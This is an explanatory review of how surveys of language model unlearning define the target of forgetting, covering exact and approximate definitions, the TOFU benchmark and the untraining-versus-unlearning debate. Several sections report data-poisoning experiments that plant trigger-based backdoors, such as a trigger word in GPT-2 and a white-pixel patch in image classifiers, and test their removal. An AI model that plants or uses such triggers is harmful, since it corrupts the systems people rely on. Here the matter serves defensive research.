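# What Counts as the Target of Unlearning in Surveys of Language Model Unlearning

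## What unlearning means and what can be its target

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained machine-learning model, or the system around it, so that it no longer has or no longer shows something it acquired in training. The idea began with personal records. For example, when a customer withdraws her data, a company may want a model trained on it to be as it would have been without that data. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use the word much more broadly, for unlearning a set of training examples, a copyrighted book, facts about a person, a concept, a dangerous capability (something a model can do across many prompts, such as answering expert questions in virology) or a behavior (a way it tends to respond, such as producing toxic text). The thing to be removed or suppressed is the *target* of unlearning. Researchers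 disagree about what kinds of thing a target can be, and this disagreement appears throughout the field's surveys, which are review articles that sort and compare its methods.

### Training, and why deletion is hard

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in some text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Developers first set these numbers by pre-training, in which the model predicts the next word throughout an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a sentence about a cat that likes playing with a ball. The model has to predict "cat" from "My", then "with" from "My cat likes playing", so one sentence supplies several predictions.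 After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make the right words more probable.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. A developer might use question-and-answer pairs to turn a pre-trained model into a chatbot, or have people rank the model's answers and then train it toward the ones they prefer. Safety fine-tuning aims to make the model's responses less harmful. Refusal training makes the model decline certain requests or reply that it does not know. Whether safety fine-tuning or refusal training counts as unlearning is disputed.

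In this procedure, each sentence adjusts the same parameters as every other sentence, and the final parameters don't record which sentence caused which change. The model therefore has no separate entry to delete for any document. In the introductory essay *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Ken Liu (2024) compares data in a trained model to a cheesecake that can't really be handed back once someone has eaten it.

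A fact rarely comes from one place. Ken Liu gives the example that Joe Biden is the US president. This was true when the essay was published, and it appeared in news articles, books, casual messages and the essay itself. To remove Harry Potter by removing training text, someone would have to find every reference to him in a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The sources of a skill are even more widely spread. A model's ability to write a detective story draws on a great many texts, including plenty that are not detective stories.

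Some researchers try to find the parameters that matter most for a given piece of knowledge. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe methods that score neurons or weights by their contribution to an unwanted output and then alter the ones that score high. They rate these methods well, both for forgetting and for leaving the rest of the model intact, though the analysis takes a lot of computation. But someone must still choose the target, by deciding which outputs are unwanted, before the scoring can start.

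Most of the field's vocabulary concerns data. The *forget set* is the examples given to an unlearning method to represent the target. The *retain set* is the training data that should not be forgotten, or a sample that stands in for it. The *retrained reference* is the model that would result from training from scratch without the targeted data, and much of the field treats it as the standard of success. Retraining would be the simplest way to unlearn, but it costs too much for a large language model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors cannot build the reference themselves because they have no access to proprietary training data.

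In the original unlearning problem, the forget set was part of the training data. With language models it need not be, and Blanco-Justicia and colleagues note that its examples can represent a general concept instead of particular training samples. For example, someone who wants to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry can collect or write new texts about it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a convenient forget set may leave out records that contributed to the target.

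When the standard for unlearning is a model retrained without the removed data, a model can forget an example perfectly and still give the correct answer to it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by removing two circles and a star from a small data set of shapes. A model trained on the remaining shapes still gets the two missing circles right, because many other circles are left, but gets the missing star wrong, because few other stars are left.

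### From records to language models

The term dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, proposed systems that could remove a piece of data and everything computed from it, then run as if the data had never existed. Their reasons included privacy, security and usability. Security was a concern because an attacker can slip false samples into a malware detector's training data, which the owner then needs to remove. The usability problem had affected a member of their laboratory, who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and news about the show kept appearing on the owner's phone even after he had deleted the search record.

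Their method stores running sums over the training data, so forgetting a sample means subtracting its contribution from those sums and updating the model. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining to remove one polluted sample took more than a day, while the subtraction took less than a second. The method requires knowing exactly which sample to subtract, and in all of their cases someone could identify it.

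The highest court of the European Union had already ruled in favor of a "right to be forgotten", and Cao and Yang mention the 171,183 links that Google had removed under that ruling by October 2014. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) then put a right to erasure into legislation. Its Article 17 entitles people to have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as the withdrawal of consent, with exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression. The article does not mention trained models. Ken Liu names it as the main motivation for the early research. That is fair for most of the work after Cao and Yang's paper, but their paper, which introduced the term "unlearning", came out before the regulation and was also concerned with attackers and bad recommendations.

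Surveys of language model unlearning add further reasons for it. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues list copyright, the correction of false or outdated training data, and alignment with human values, by which they mean removing discriminatory or harmful tendencies. Li and colleagues give privacy, copyright and social bias. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, aim to extend the subject from removing privacy-related data to removing unwanted capabilities, and their concerns include cyberattacks and bioweapons. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, also suggest efficiency, since a model might drop abilities that an outside tool performs better.

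Ken Liu sorts such motives into two groups. Some people want to revoke access to data that belong to them, and they may need proof that the data are gone. Others want to correct a model that learned something bad, and they may accept one that tests as safe enough. The difference affects what a request can contain. A customer can name her record, but someone who wants a model to stop helping with weapons usually has no list of documents and may not care which ones were responsible. Xu and colleagues therefore allow for requests that identify no part of the training data.

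### An imaginary corpus

Suppose a developer trains a language model on 10,000 documents. Ten of them together contain the full text of a novel, a murder mystery set in a lighthouse. Another ninety are reviews, plot summaries, and student essays about the novel, plus an interview with its author. The remaining 9,900 are unrelated to it, though a few hundred are other murder mysteries. The developer then receives a request to make the model forget the novel. That request could mean at least four things.

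The developer could take it as a request to remove the influence of the ten documents. The retrained reference is then a model trained on the other 9,990. Such a model could probably name the murderer and describe the ending, because ninety documents discuss them. It could not recite the chapters, except for passages that reviewers quoted. In *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) call this dataset-defined deletion and want to reserve the term for it.

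The request could also mean removing everything the model learned from all hundred documents. The reference model would then train on the other 9,900, and the unlearned model should lose the murderer's name as well as the chapters. The forget set might still contain only the ten documents, or those and a handful of reviews, so the method would have to remove the influence of the other discussions without access to them. This task is concept removal, which requires removing the influence of every training example of the concept, including those outside the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for it and call the removal of the ten documents "untraining". Two papers from the same year, both calling for stricter language, thus use the same word for different tasks. The example also assumes that somebody has counted the ninety discussions, but Triantafillou and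 colleagues concede that in practice it may be impossible to specify every instance of a concept.

Perhaps the author objects to imitations and wants the model to lose the ability to write such a story. Deleting all hundred documents might not achieve that, since the model can learn to plot a murder from other mysteries and to describe a lighthouse from many other texts. A developer could keep deleting documents until the ability disappeared, but the model would also lose much that nobody had objected to. The natural test is whether the model can no longer write such a story. A model could pass that test and still summarize the novel accurately.

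Or the author may only want the model to stop talking about the book. A filter that blocks every reply containing the title would largely achieve this without changing the model's parameters. Training the model to say that it has never heard of the novel would also largely work. Both are forms of suppression, which makes an output less likely or blocks it without showing that what produced it is gone. A user who got around the filter might still obtain whole chapters.

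A developer can completely satisfy one of these wishes and fail to satisfy another. A model perfectly retrained on the 9,990 documents can still discuss the lighthouse murder freely. A good filter prevents such discussion but leaves the novel's text as recoverable from the parameters as it was before.

Real requests are just as imprecise. Yoon and colleagues observe that "forget Stephen King" could refer to facts about his life, his works, quotations or discussion of the adaptations. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a model forget Harry Potter. Liu and colleagues describe the aim as stopping the model from generating Harry Potter content, whether it had learned it from the books, blog posts or the news. That target resembles the hundred documents in its sources, but its aim is close to a request for silence.

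### What a survey's definition decides

A survey sorts the papers on a topic into kinds, compares the kinds and points out gaps. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues posted a survey of language model unlearning in April 2024. Liu and colleagues posted theirs the same year and published it in a journal in 2025. Li and colleagues followed in March 2025, Qiu and colleagues in October 2025, and Lizzo and Heck in January 2026. The most recent are *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (July 2026), which treats unlearning as a security measure, and a survey by Xu and colleagues (September 2026), which also covers systems with memory and tools.

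A survey's definition of unlearning determines which methods it compares. Li and colleagues rate ten kinds of method for robust forgetting, preservation of the model's usefulness, and efficiency. Methods that work only on a model's inputs and outputs, such as filters, score low on robust forgetting and high on the other two. The comparison makes sense if blocking an answer counts as unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would exclude filters, because a filter doesn't change the parameters and so removes nothing the model learned. A developer deciding how to deal with the lighthouse novel would get a different shortlist of methods from each paper.

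Newcomers also get their idea of what "forgotten" means from surveys. Li and colleagues offer their classification to help researchers find their areas of interest, and Lizzo and Heck hope theirs will serve as a roadmap. If a survey teaches readers that a model has forgotten something when it no longer gives the answer, they will test the model by asking, and one that refuses every question about the novel will get a perfect score. If they learn instead that the model should match the retrained reference, they will count many of those refusals as errors, since a model trained on the ninety discussions would have answered.

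This confusion has already affected published results. TOFU, a widely used benchmark about fictitious authors, compares an unlearned model with a retrained one. Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the answer as success.

A field with several purposes may need several definitions. Ken Liu accepts this, saying that the right one depends on the task, the data, the algorithm and the goal. That works as long as authors state which definition they are using and test for it. Qiu and colleagues, after reviewing more than 180 papers, still list the lack of a strict and consistent definition among the field's open problems. More modestly, Xu and colleagues treat deleting a record, suppressing an answer and clearing a system's memory as different outcomes and want separate evidence for each.

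## Training examples as the target

The oldest view is that the target of unlearning is a list of training examples. Yoon and colleagues defend the strictest form of this view and would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of such a list. Triantafillou and colleagues call this task "untraining".

Yoon and colleagues' main reason is that other requests require someone to decide what they cover. If a company wants its model to forget how to make bombs, it has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. If it wants the model to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it has to decide whether the model may still place the Eiffel Tower in the capital of France. Two careful engineers could decide differently without either being wrong. A list of training examples removes this decision because it specifies exactly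 which documents to forget, and there is a fact about what training without them would have produced, even if nobody ever does that training.

Developers can also act directly on a list of training examples. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a developer can treat the training data, unlike a model's parameters, as a database and delete items from it before training a new model. A developer can remove a particular scientific paper about viruses this way, but not the general idea of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which a model may pick up from many texts.

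### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the full training data, F the forget set, and R everything in D except F. Two training runs on the same data usually give slightly different models, because the parameters start at random values and the examples come in a random order. The definition therefore compares probabilities. The random variable Θ_R is the model that retraining on R produces, and the random variable Θ′ is the model that the unlearning method produces from the original model and F.

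Unlearning is *exact* if

L(Θ′) = L(Θ_R)

where L stands for the distribution of a random model, meaning all the models that could result and how likely each one is. The equation has to hold for every D and every F. Yoon and colleagues say that large models can rarely meet this standard, and that most researchers use an approximate version. A popular one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person's data. It requires that, for every set S of possible models,

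Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model belongs to S, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small deviation from that limit. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact.

For example, let S be all the models that name the murderer in the lighthouse novel when asked. Suppose retraining produces such a model with probability 0.20, and ε is 0.1. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first inequality limits the probability after unlearning to at most 0.221 plus δ. The second requires it to be at least about 0.181 if δ is zero. A method that made every model refuse the question would fail because it would reduce the probability to zero, whereas retraining sometimes leaves the answer in place.

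Researchers can choose other measures of distance, and they can compare the models' answers instead of their parameters, but the reference stays the same. For instance, *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, a 2026 paper on language models, defines exact unlearning as retraining and approximate unlearning as coming close to it. But nobody can check the inequalities directly, as Yoon and colleagues concede in their conference slides. Doing so would require comparing whole distributions of models, and most developers can barely afford to train a single model.

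### What a correct deletion keeps and what it removes

By this definition, a model that has correctly unlearned the lighthouse novel should still be able to name the murderer whenever the retrained reference could. Yoon and colleagues accept this. They also accept that deletion can make a model less reliable, because without the deleted evidence it may give a plausible false answer where it used to give a true one. They think that someone who wants the model to withhold the answer regardless of what it can learn from the remaining data is asking for a policy about outputs.

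The definition is more demanding about skills. Yoon and colleagues use the term *derived capability* for something a model can do that is plausibly due to the forget set and extends beyond its examples. In their main illustration, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning traces (worked solutions) written by another company's model. The other company later demands that the developer unlearn the traces, but by then the model has become better at mathematics in general. The model could pass a test based on the problems in the traces by refusing every one of them, and still keep all of the improvement.

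Suppose the model solved 50% of a set of new problems before training on the traces and 70% afterwards, and that a model retrained without them solves 52%. Under this definition, a correctly unlearned model should also solve about 52%, even though the developer loses a skill that customers wanted. Yoon and colleagues say that a method designed to keep such a skill may well be useful but has not unlearned the data.

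This applies only to skills that the retrained model lacks, so whether a skill "came from" some data depends on what else was in the corpus. If two companies' traces are each enough to teach the same mathematics, perfectly deleting either set alone leaves the skill intact.

### Poisoned data as a test

Data poisoning is a good test of whether a method removes derived capabilities, because an attacker who adds altered examples to the training data wants the model to misbehave elsewhere and doesn't care whether it can recite them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data for two models. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, to classify 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. They then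 gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used for the original training.

The researchers tried several kinds of poison. One made the image classifier mislabel particular pictures, one made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer when a review contained a trigger word such as "Disney", and another lowered the classifier's overall accuracy. They also devised a poison that does no noticeable harm. They added faint random noise to some examples, recorded the noise, and compared it with the model's responses to tell whether it still affected the model.

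None of the eight methods removed all the poisons. With 2.5% of the pictures poisoned to lower accuracy, the classifier got 69.6% of its test pictures right. Retraining on clean data raised this to 89.2%, and continuing to train the poisoned model on the clean data raised it to 86.7%. Gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the forget set less probable, lowered accuracy to 10%, the same as random guessing. Continued training was the best method against this poison but typically failed against the targeted and noise poisons. Gradient ascent helped against those two in the image classifier but did not help as much in GPT-2.

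Most of the methods did well on a common audit, which uses how well the model predicts an example to infer whether it was in the training data. The noise test still found traces of the deleted examples after every method. Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they support with experiments on simpler models. The first is that poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones do. The second is that they move the parameters in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data does little to reverse the change.

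These models are small by today's standards and the methods date from 2024 or before, so the results do not show that poison is impossible to remove. *MUBox* (2025), a later set of tests on image models, found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. But in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, the methods fell short of retraining even though they had the full list of examples to delete, which is as well specified as a target can be. An evaluator who checked only the answers to those examples could easily have missed the shortfall.

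### TOFU and the truth ratio

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) made the retrained reference practical by using fictitious people. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. In an early trial with 50 authors, most were born between 1970 and 1980 and their book titles were full of "echoes" and "whispers", so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details to get more variety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on the resulting 4,000 question-answer pairs. The task is to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

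Because the authors don't exist, the models can't have learned about them in pre-training. The reference therefore requires only a second fine-tuning run that starts from the same pre-trained model and leaves out the authors to be forgotten.

To compare a model with this reference, Maini and colleagues use a *truth ratio*. For each question about a forgotten author,

truth ratio = average probability of the wrong answers ÷ probability of a reworded correct answer

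with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. One invented author, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and a wrong answer gives her genre as romance. If a model assigns the wrong answers an average probability of 0.1 and the correct one 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that it knows the genre. A model that had never come across her might give a ratio closer to 1. The correct answer is a rewording because fine-tuning may have made the original wording unusually probable.

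The questions about the forgotten authors produce one set of ratios for the unlearned model and another for the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues use the p-value as their score for forgetting, so higher is better, and a score below 0.05 means that the test detects a difference between the models. A high score is still much weaker evidence than the (ε, δ) definition would require, because the test compares only one quantity and, with only 40 questions about two authors, could easily miss a modest difference.

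None of the four methods in the original TOFU paper reached a score of 0.05 when forgetting two authors. Some scored well with larger forget sets, but they left the model unusable. When asked about one author's plans, a model just repeated the word "running". Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a score of 0.99 on the two-author task. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's de facto testbed.

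TOFU is unusual in that the 20 pairs about an author are the model's only source on that author, so deleting the examples is the same as removing everything the model knows about the person. Maini and colleagues chose this design with a private individual in mind who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They acknowledge that finding the right forget set is a major challenge in itself, which their benchmark avoids by providing the set.

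### How much text counts as one example

Defining the target as a list of examples requires dividing text into pieces, which can be done in many ways. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the passages. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly matched, the share fell to about 1%.

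In some cases the data still contained near-duplicates or shorter fragments of the passage, and in others the passage was predictable, such as a run of numbers. The researchers also taught a model to complete a passage by fine-tuning it on data they built to contain no long stretch of that passage. Whether a text "was in the training data" thus depends on how long a shared run of words has to be to count as a copy, and they found no length that works in every case.

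Yoon and colleagues reply to a version of this objection. They argue that if a retrained model repeats a deleted text because it learned the text from permitted copies, the deletion worked. This is a good answer to the claim that the retrained model is the wrong reference, but it doesn't help anyone decide which copies should have been on the list. In the experiment, that decision made the difference between 40% and 1%.

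The difficulty recurs within a single record. A sentence that gives an author's birthplace contains one private fact and several ordinary words. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, argue that only the "unwanted words" should be the target and that a model should keep the "general words" around them. They tried separating the two by asking ChatGPT-4, and also by hiding each word in turn and having DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it from the rest. They classed a word as general if DistilBERT guessed it correctly and as unwanted if it did not.

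Zhou and colleagues tested this on TOFU's ten-author task. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, reduced the model's score for general usefulness from 0.76 to 0.11 when applied to whole answers. Applying it only to the unwanted words still reduced the score by 74%. The researchers then added a step that retrains the model on the general words, and changed how the method suppresses the unwanted ones. These changes preserved far more of the model's usefulness, with about the same degree of forgetting.

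Most of this is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' definition. A model retrained without the sentence would still have learned the phrase "was born in" from many others, so a method that damages the phrase moves the model away from the retrained reference. The definition therefore already counts the problem Zhou and colleagues found as a fault in the methods. But the person making the request may want only her address removed and the rest of the record kept, a case Yoon and colleagues do not cover. One could extend their definition by retraining on a copy of the record with the address blacked out, though someone would still have to choose which words to black out. DistilBERT is poorly suited to that choice because it would class an easily guessed secret as general.

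### The cost of the reference

The cost of retraining grows with the number of deletion requests, and Bogen and colleagues note that thousands of people might each make one. A developer could retrain once for each batch of requests, but would still have to retrain repeatedly.

Yoon and colleagues answer that a standard stays the same however expensive it is to meet. They don't expect every researcher to retrain a frontier model. They suggest the best available substitute: repeating only the fine-tuning stage, retraining a smaller model, or using the last version saved before the model was trained on the forget set. They say researchers should explain what the substitute stands for and where it falls short, and that anyone without a substitute should describe the work as something other than unlearning. This is convincing as an argument about what to call "unlearning", but a developer who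 receives a deletion request and can't afford to retrain still needs a cheaper method that comes close to retraining, and there are reasons to doubt that one exists.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied "local" methods, which compute their updates from the forget set alone. These methods need less compute because the amount does not grow with the rest of the data. Yu and colleagues show that a local method's effect depends on the order of a model's training stages.

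They prove this for a simple case. Two linear models are trained on the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different parameters. Gradient ascent on the same forget set then makes this difference grow exponentially. If it grew by 10% per step, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. The two models therefore cannot both end up close to the same reference.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on general instructions, TOFU's fictional author profiles, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. The first three always came in that order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then tried to make the models unlearn the refusals. The resulting loss of accuracy in mathematics varied by more than 20% between orders. Forgetting was nearly always slowest when the refusals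 had come last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average log probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 if the refusals had come first and by only 2.9 if they had come last.

In a smaller experiment, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer, along with a refusal, and then unlearned one of the wordings. In four of the six training orders, only that wording became less likely. In the other two, the alternative wording did too. So even with the same method and forget set, the order of training can determine whether a model loses a sentence or something closer to its meaning.

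Without the refusals, all four sequences in the main experiment consist of the same three stages in the same order. The four models therefore share a reference, apart from random variation, and if they now differ greatly from one another, they can't all match it. A defender of the definition could argue that a model's history is part of how it was trained, so models with different histories should have different references, but this doesn't defend the methods here because the histories are the same once the refusals are removed.

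The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yu and colleagues argue that a method can't be local, ignore the model's history and reliably match retraining all at once, and they take this as a reason to rethink the definition. They exclude methods that use the retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods, which come with a proof under stronger assumptions. Retraining always succeeds. Yoon and colleagues do not discuss the paper, but their distinction between a standard and the means of reaching it applies here, and the result seems to count against methods that use little compute more than against the standard. One of their substitutes avoids the problem in some cases. If the refusals came last, the version saved just before them is the reference, and the developer can go back to it. If they came earlier, the developer can repeat the later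 stages from the saved version. Neither option helps with a novel that was in the pre-training data from the start.

Local methods have trouble even without stages. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that the trained model and the forget set do not always contain enough information to determine the result of retraining. Imagine a learner that keeps only the smallest number it has seen. It keeps 3 whether the data are 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. After the 3 is deleted, retraining gives 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. An unlearning method given only the stored 3 and the request to delete it cannot determine which result is correct. For learners of this general kind, the information a model has to store grows at least in proportion to the number of deletions it should be able to handle.

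A developer who expects deletion requests therefore has to keep the remaining data or some record of it. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) describes a case where a compact record is enough. The method trains only a linear layer on top of an unchanged large model and keeps running sums over the data, much as Cao and Yang's method did. Subtracting a deleted example's contribution from these sums gives exactly the layer that retraining would give, regardless of the order of additions and deletions. The method does not remove anything the large model itself learned.

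### When nobody has the full list

All of these methods start from a complete forget set, but the owner of a poisoned model has often found only some of the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining without the known examples then fails as a gold standard, because the new model learns the same trigger from the poisoned examples still in the data.

Yoon and colleagues allow for missing records, and again advise stating a substitute reference or calling the goal something else. This keeps the claims accurate, but the owner of the poisoned model wants the whole trigger gone, including whatever came from unidentified examples. A similar problem arises when someone asks for a subject to be forgotten but can supply only a few of the texts that taught it.

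## Concepts as the target

Someone who asks a developer to make a model forget a subject usually points to a few texts on it and expects the model to forget everything else about it too. Triantafillou and colleagues base their definition of unlearning on this expectation in *Is Your Algorithm Unlearning or Untraining?*, first posted in April 2026. They treat the target as a concept and the forget set as only examples of it.

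Their argument starts from the difference between training and learning. Training reduces a model's errors on a finite set of examples, while learning reduces its errors on the whole population those examples came from, including cases the model has never seen. For example, a developer who trains a classifier on a thousand pictures of cats wants it to recognize other cats. Untraining undoes the effect of those thousand pictures. Unlearning should generalize, like learning, so a method given some examples of a concept should also remove what the model got from other examples of that concept.

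If unlearning covered only the listed examples, a developer asked to unlearn a few pictures in an artist's style could do so perfectly, and the model could still imitate the artist.

Some researchers use the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", but Triantafillou and colleagues find them ambiguous. When a developer gives an unlearning method ten documents, the model might not change, might lose only those documents, or might lose their whole subject. "Data unlearning" could describe all three outcomes, because "data" could mean either what the developer gave the method or what the method removed from the model. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore define each task by the model it should produce.

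### Two reference models

Let D be the training data and S the forget set. S_full is the set of all examples of the concept in D, so it contains S. If A is the training procedure, the two reference models are

untraining: A(D \ S)

unlearning: A(D \ S_full)

where the backslash means "leaving out". Triantafillou and colleagues leave open how to measure closeness to a reference, and the (ε, δ) inequalities could serve for both tasks. If the forget set already contains every example of the concept, the tasks are identical.

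The lighthouse novel shows how much they can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model answers 95% of a set of questions about the book correctly. A model retrained without the ten documents that contain the book's text answers 80% correctly, because the reviews and summaries cover most of the plot. A model retrained without any of the hundred documents answers 2% correctly, through lucky guesses.

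| Score after unlearning | Goal: remove the ten documents (reference 80%) | Goal: remove the concept (reference 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Success | Failure, since the model still knows the book |
| 2% | Failure, since the model lost what the other ninety documents taught it | Success |
| 40% | Failure | Failure |

A paper that measured only the drop from 95% would rank the 2% model first, whatever the request was. It would also count the 40% model as a fair result, though that model matches neither reference. Matching a reference's score is only a minimum requirement, because two models can both answer 80% of the questions correctly but miss different ones.

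The choice of goal also affects which audits make sense. Suppose an auditor examines how well the unlearned model predicts the ten documents and can't tell that they were in the training data. That is a good sign that untraining worked, but weak evidence that the concept is gone, since the same audit on the ninety reviews and essays might easily show that the model was trained on them.

### Memorization and cross-influence

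How much the two goals differ depends on how individual examples affect a model. Triantafillou and colleagues use two scores from earlier research to describe this. The *memorization score* of example i is

mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, with f from A(D)] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i, with f from A(D \ {x_i})]

Here x_i is the input, y_i is its label in the training data, and f is a model produced by the training procedure. The score is how much including the example in the training data raises the probability that the model predicts that label. Their example is a picture of a cat that someone has labeled "chair". If a model trained on the picture predicts "chair" with probability 0.90, and one trained without it does so with 0.01, the score is 0.89. A correctly labeled picture of an ordinary cat would score close to zero because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other cat pictures.

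*Cross-influence* measures the effect of example i on a different example j:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, with f from A(D)] − Pr[f(x_j) = y_j, with f from A(D \ {x_i})]

For instance, if an interview with a novelist is the only document that explains why she chose a lighthouse, it may have a high cross-influence on a question about that choice.

If the examples in a forget set have low memorization and cross-influence scores, untraining them changes almost nothing. If they are memorized but have little cross-influence, the model loses them and keeps everything else. If both scores are high, the model also gets worse at other examples. Concept removal always aims for a model that does no better on the concept than one that never trained on any example of it. When the forget set contains only examples with low memorization scores, a developer who wants untraining can leave the model unchanged,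 while one who wants to remove the concept may have to change the model drastically.

This conclusion may not hold for documents that overlap, because both scores leave out only one example at a time. If two documents contain the same chapter, each may score near zero because the model can still learn the chapter from the other, yet deleting both could remove it. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for models trained with differential privacy, where untraining one record requires no work but the guarantee weakens as the number of records grows.

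They also use their distinction to reinterpret a known weakness of negative preference optimization. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes cases in which this method lowers the probability of an answer but the model still expresses its content in other words. In one case, about Wei-Jun Chen, an invented author from TOFU, the unlearned model gave the original answer a probability of 0.29 and replied in mostly different words, which would suggest successful forgetting. But the reply still traced the sustainability themes in his work to Taipei, as the original answer did. For another author, Kalkidan Abera, the model still discussed the effects of modern diets on health, but in Africa instead of the whole world.

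Triantafillou and colleagues ask whether this is a failure of the method, which may have been suited only to untraining. The question is fair for a model trained on the whole internet, where other documents could have taught it the same content. It is less convincing for TOFU's invented authors, for whom S and S_full are the same. A retrained model would not know about Taipei unless the question revealed it. If the question did not, the surviving paraphrase is a failure under both definitions.

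### When developers find only some of the data

The best experimental support for the concept view comes from corrupted training data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a developer has found only part of the corruption. In one test, they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 small training pictures in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They turned a few pixels white in the bottom right corner of each of the 500 and gave them all the same label, so the classifier learned to give that label to any picture with the white patch. In the other test, they labeled half of the cats as dogs and half of the dogs as cats.

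They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the corrupted pictures, in steps of 10%, and left the rest in the training data. They measured how often the resulting model correctly labeled new pictures of the affected kind (those with the white patch, or those of cats and dogs).

Retraining without the known poisoned pictures brought no improvement when fewer than 80% of the poisoned pictures were known. Even at 80%, the roughly 100 that remained among nearly 50,000 pictures kept the trigger working. Most of the other methods also failed, since they too trained on data that still contained poison. With the cats and dogs, retraining improved the model steadily as more of the wrong labels became known.

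Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the parameters that matter far more for the forget set than for the remaining data, did much better than retraining against the poison. It restored accuracy on pictures with the white patch when only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures were known, and it took less than two minutes, compared with 50 minutes for retraining. But it also reduced accuracy on other pictures by about 9 percentage points from 90.5%, and it did not help with the confused cats and dogs. Looking for the reason, Goel and colleagues found that a few parameters were up to about 800 times as important for the poisoned pictures as for the rest, which made them easy to single out. In the cat and dog test, no parameter reached a ratio of 200.

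*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences by how much the corrupted examples have in common, which it calls *statistical regularity*. Random wrong labels have low regularity. If a developer misses one, the model may keep getting that picture wrong, but the damage hardly spreads. A trigger has high regularity, so a few leftover examples are enough to teach the model the whole pattern again. Concepts are like triggers, so deleting ten reviews of a much-discussed novel achieves very little if eighty others remain.

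Schoepf and colleagues add new neurons to the trained network and suppress the known corrupted examples in the old part. They then train on all the data again, sending every known corrupted example along one shared path through the new neurons. The corruption tends to collect there, including some from undiscovered examples, after which they discard the new neurons. They tested this method on random label errors, swapped classes and a trigger, with ten different shares of the corrupted examples known. On average, the original model gave the correct label to 35.3% of the corrupted pictures. Retraining without the known ones raised this to 53.6% and their method raised it to 81.2%, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed near 90%.

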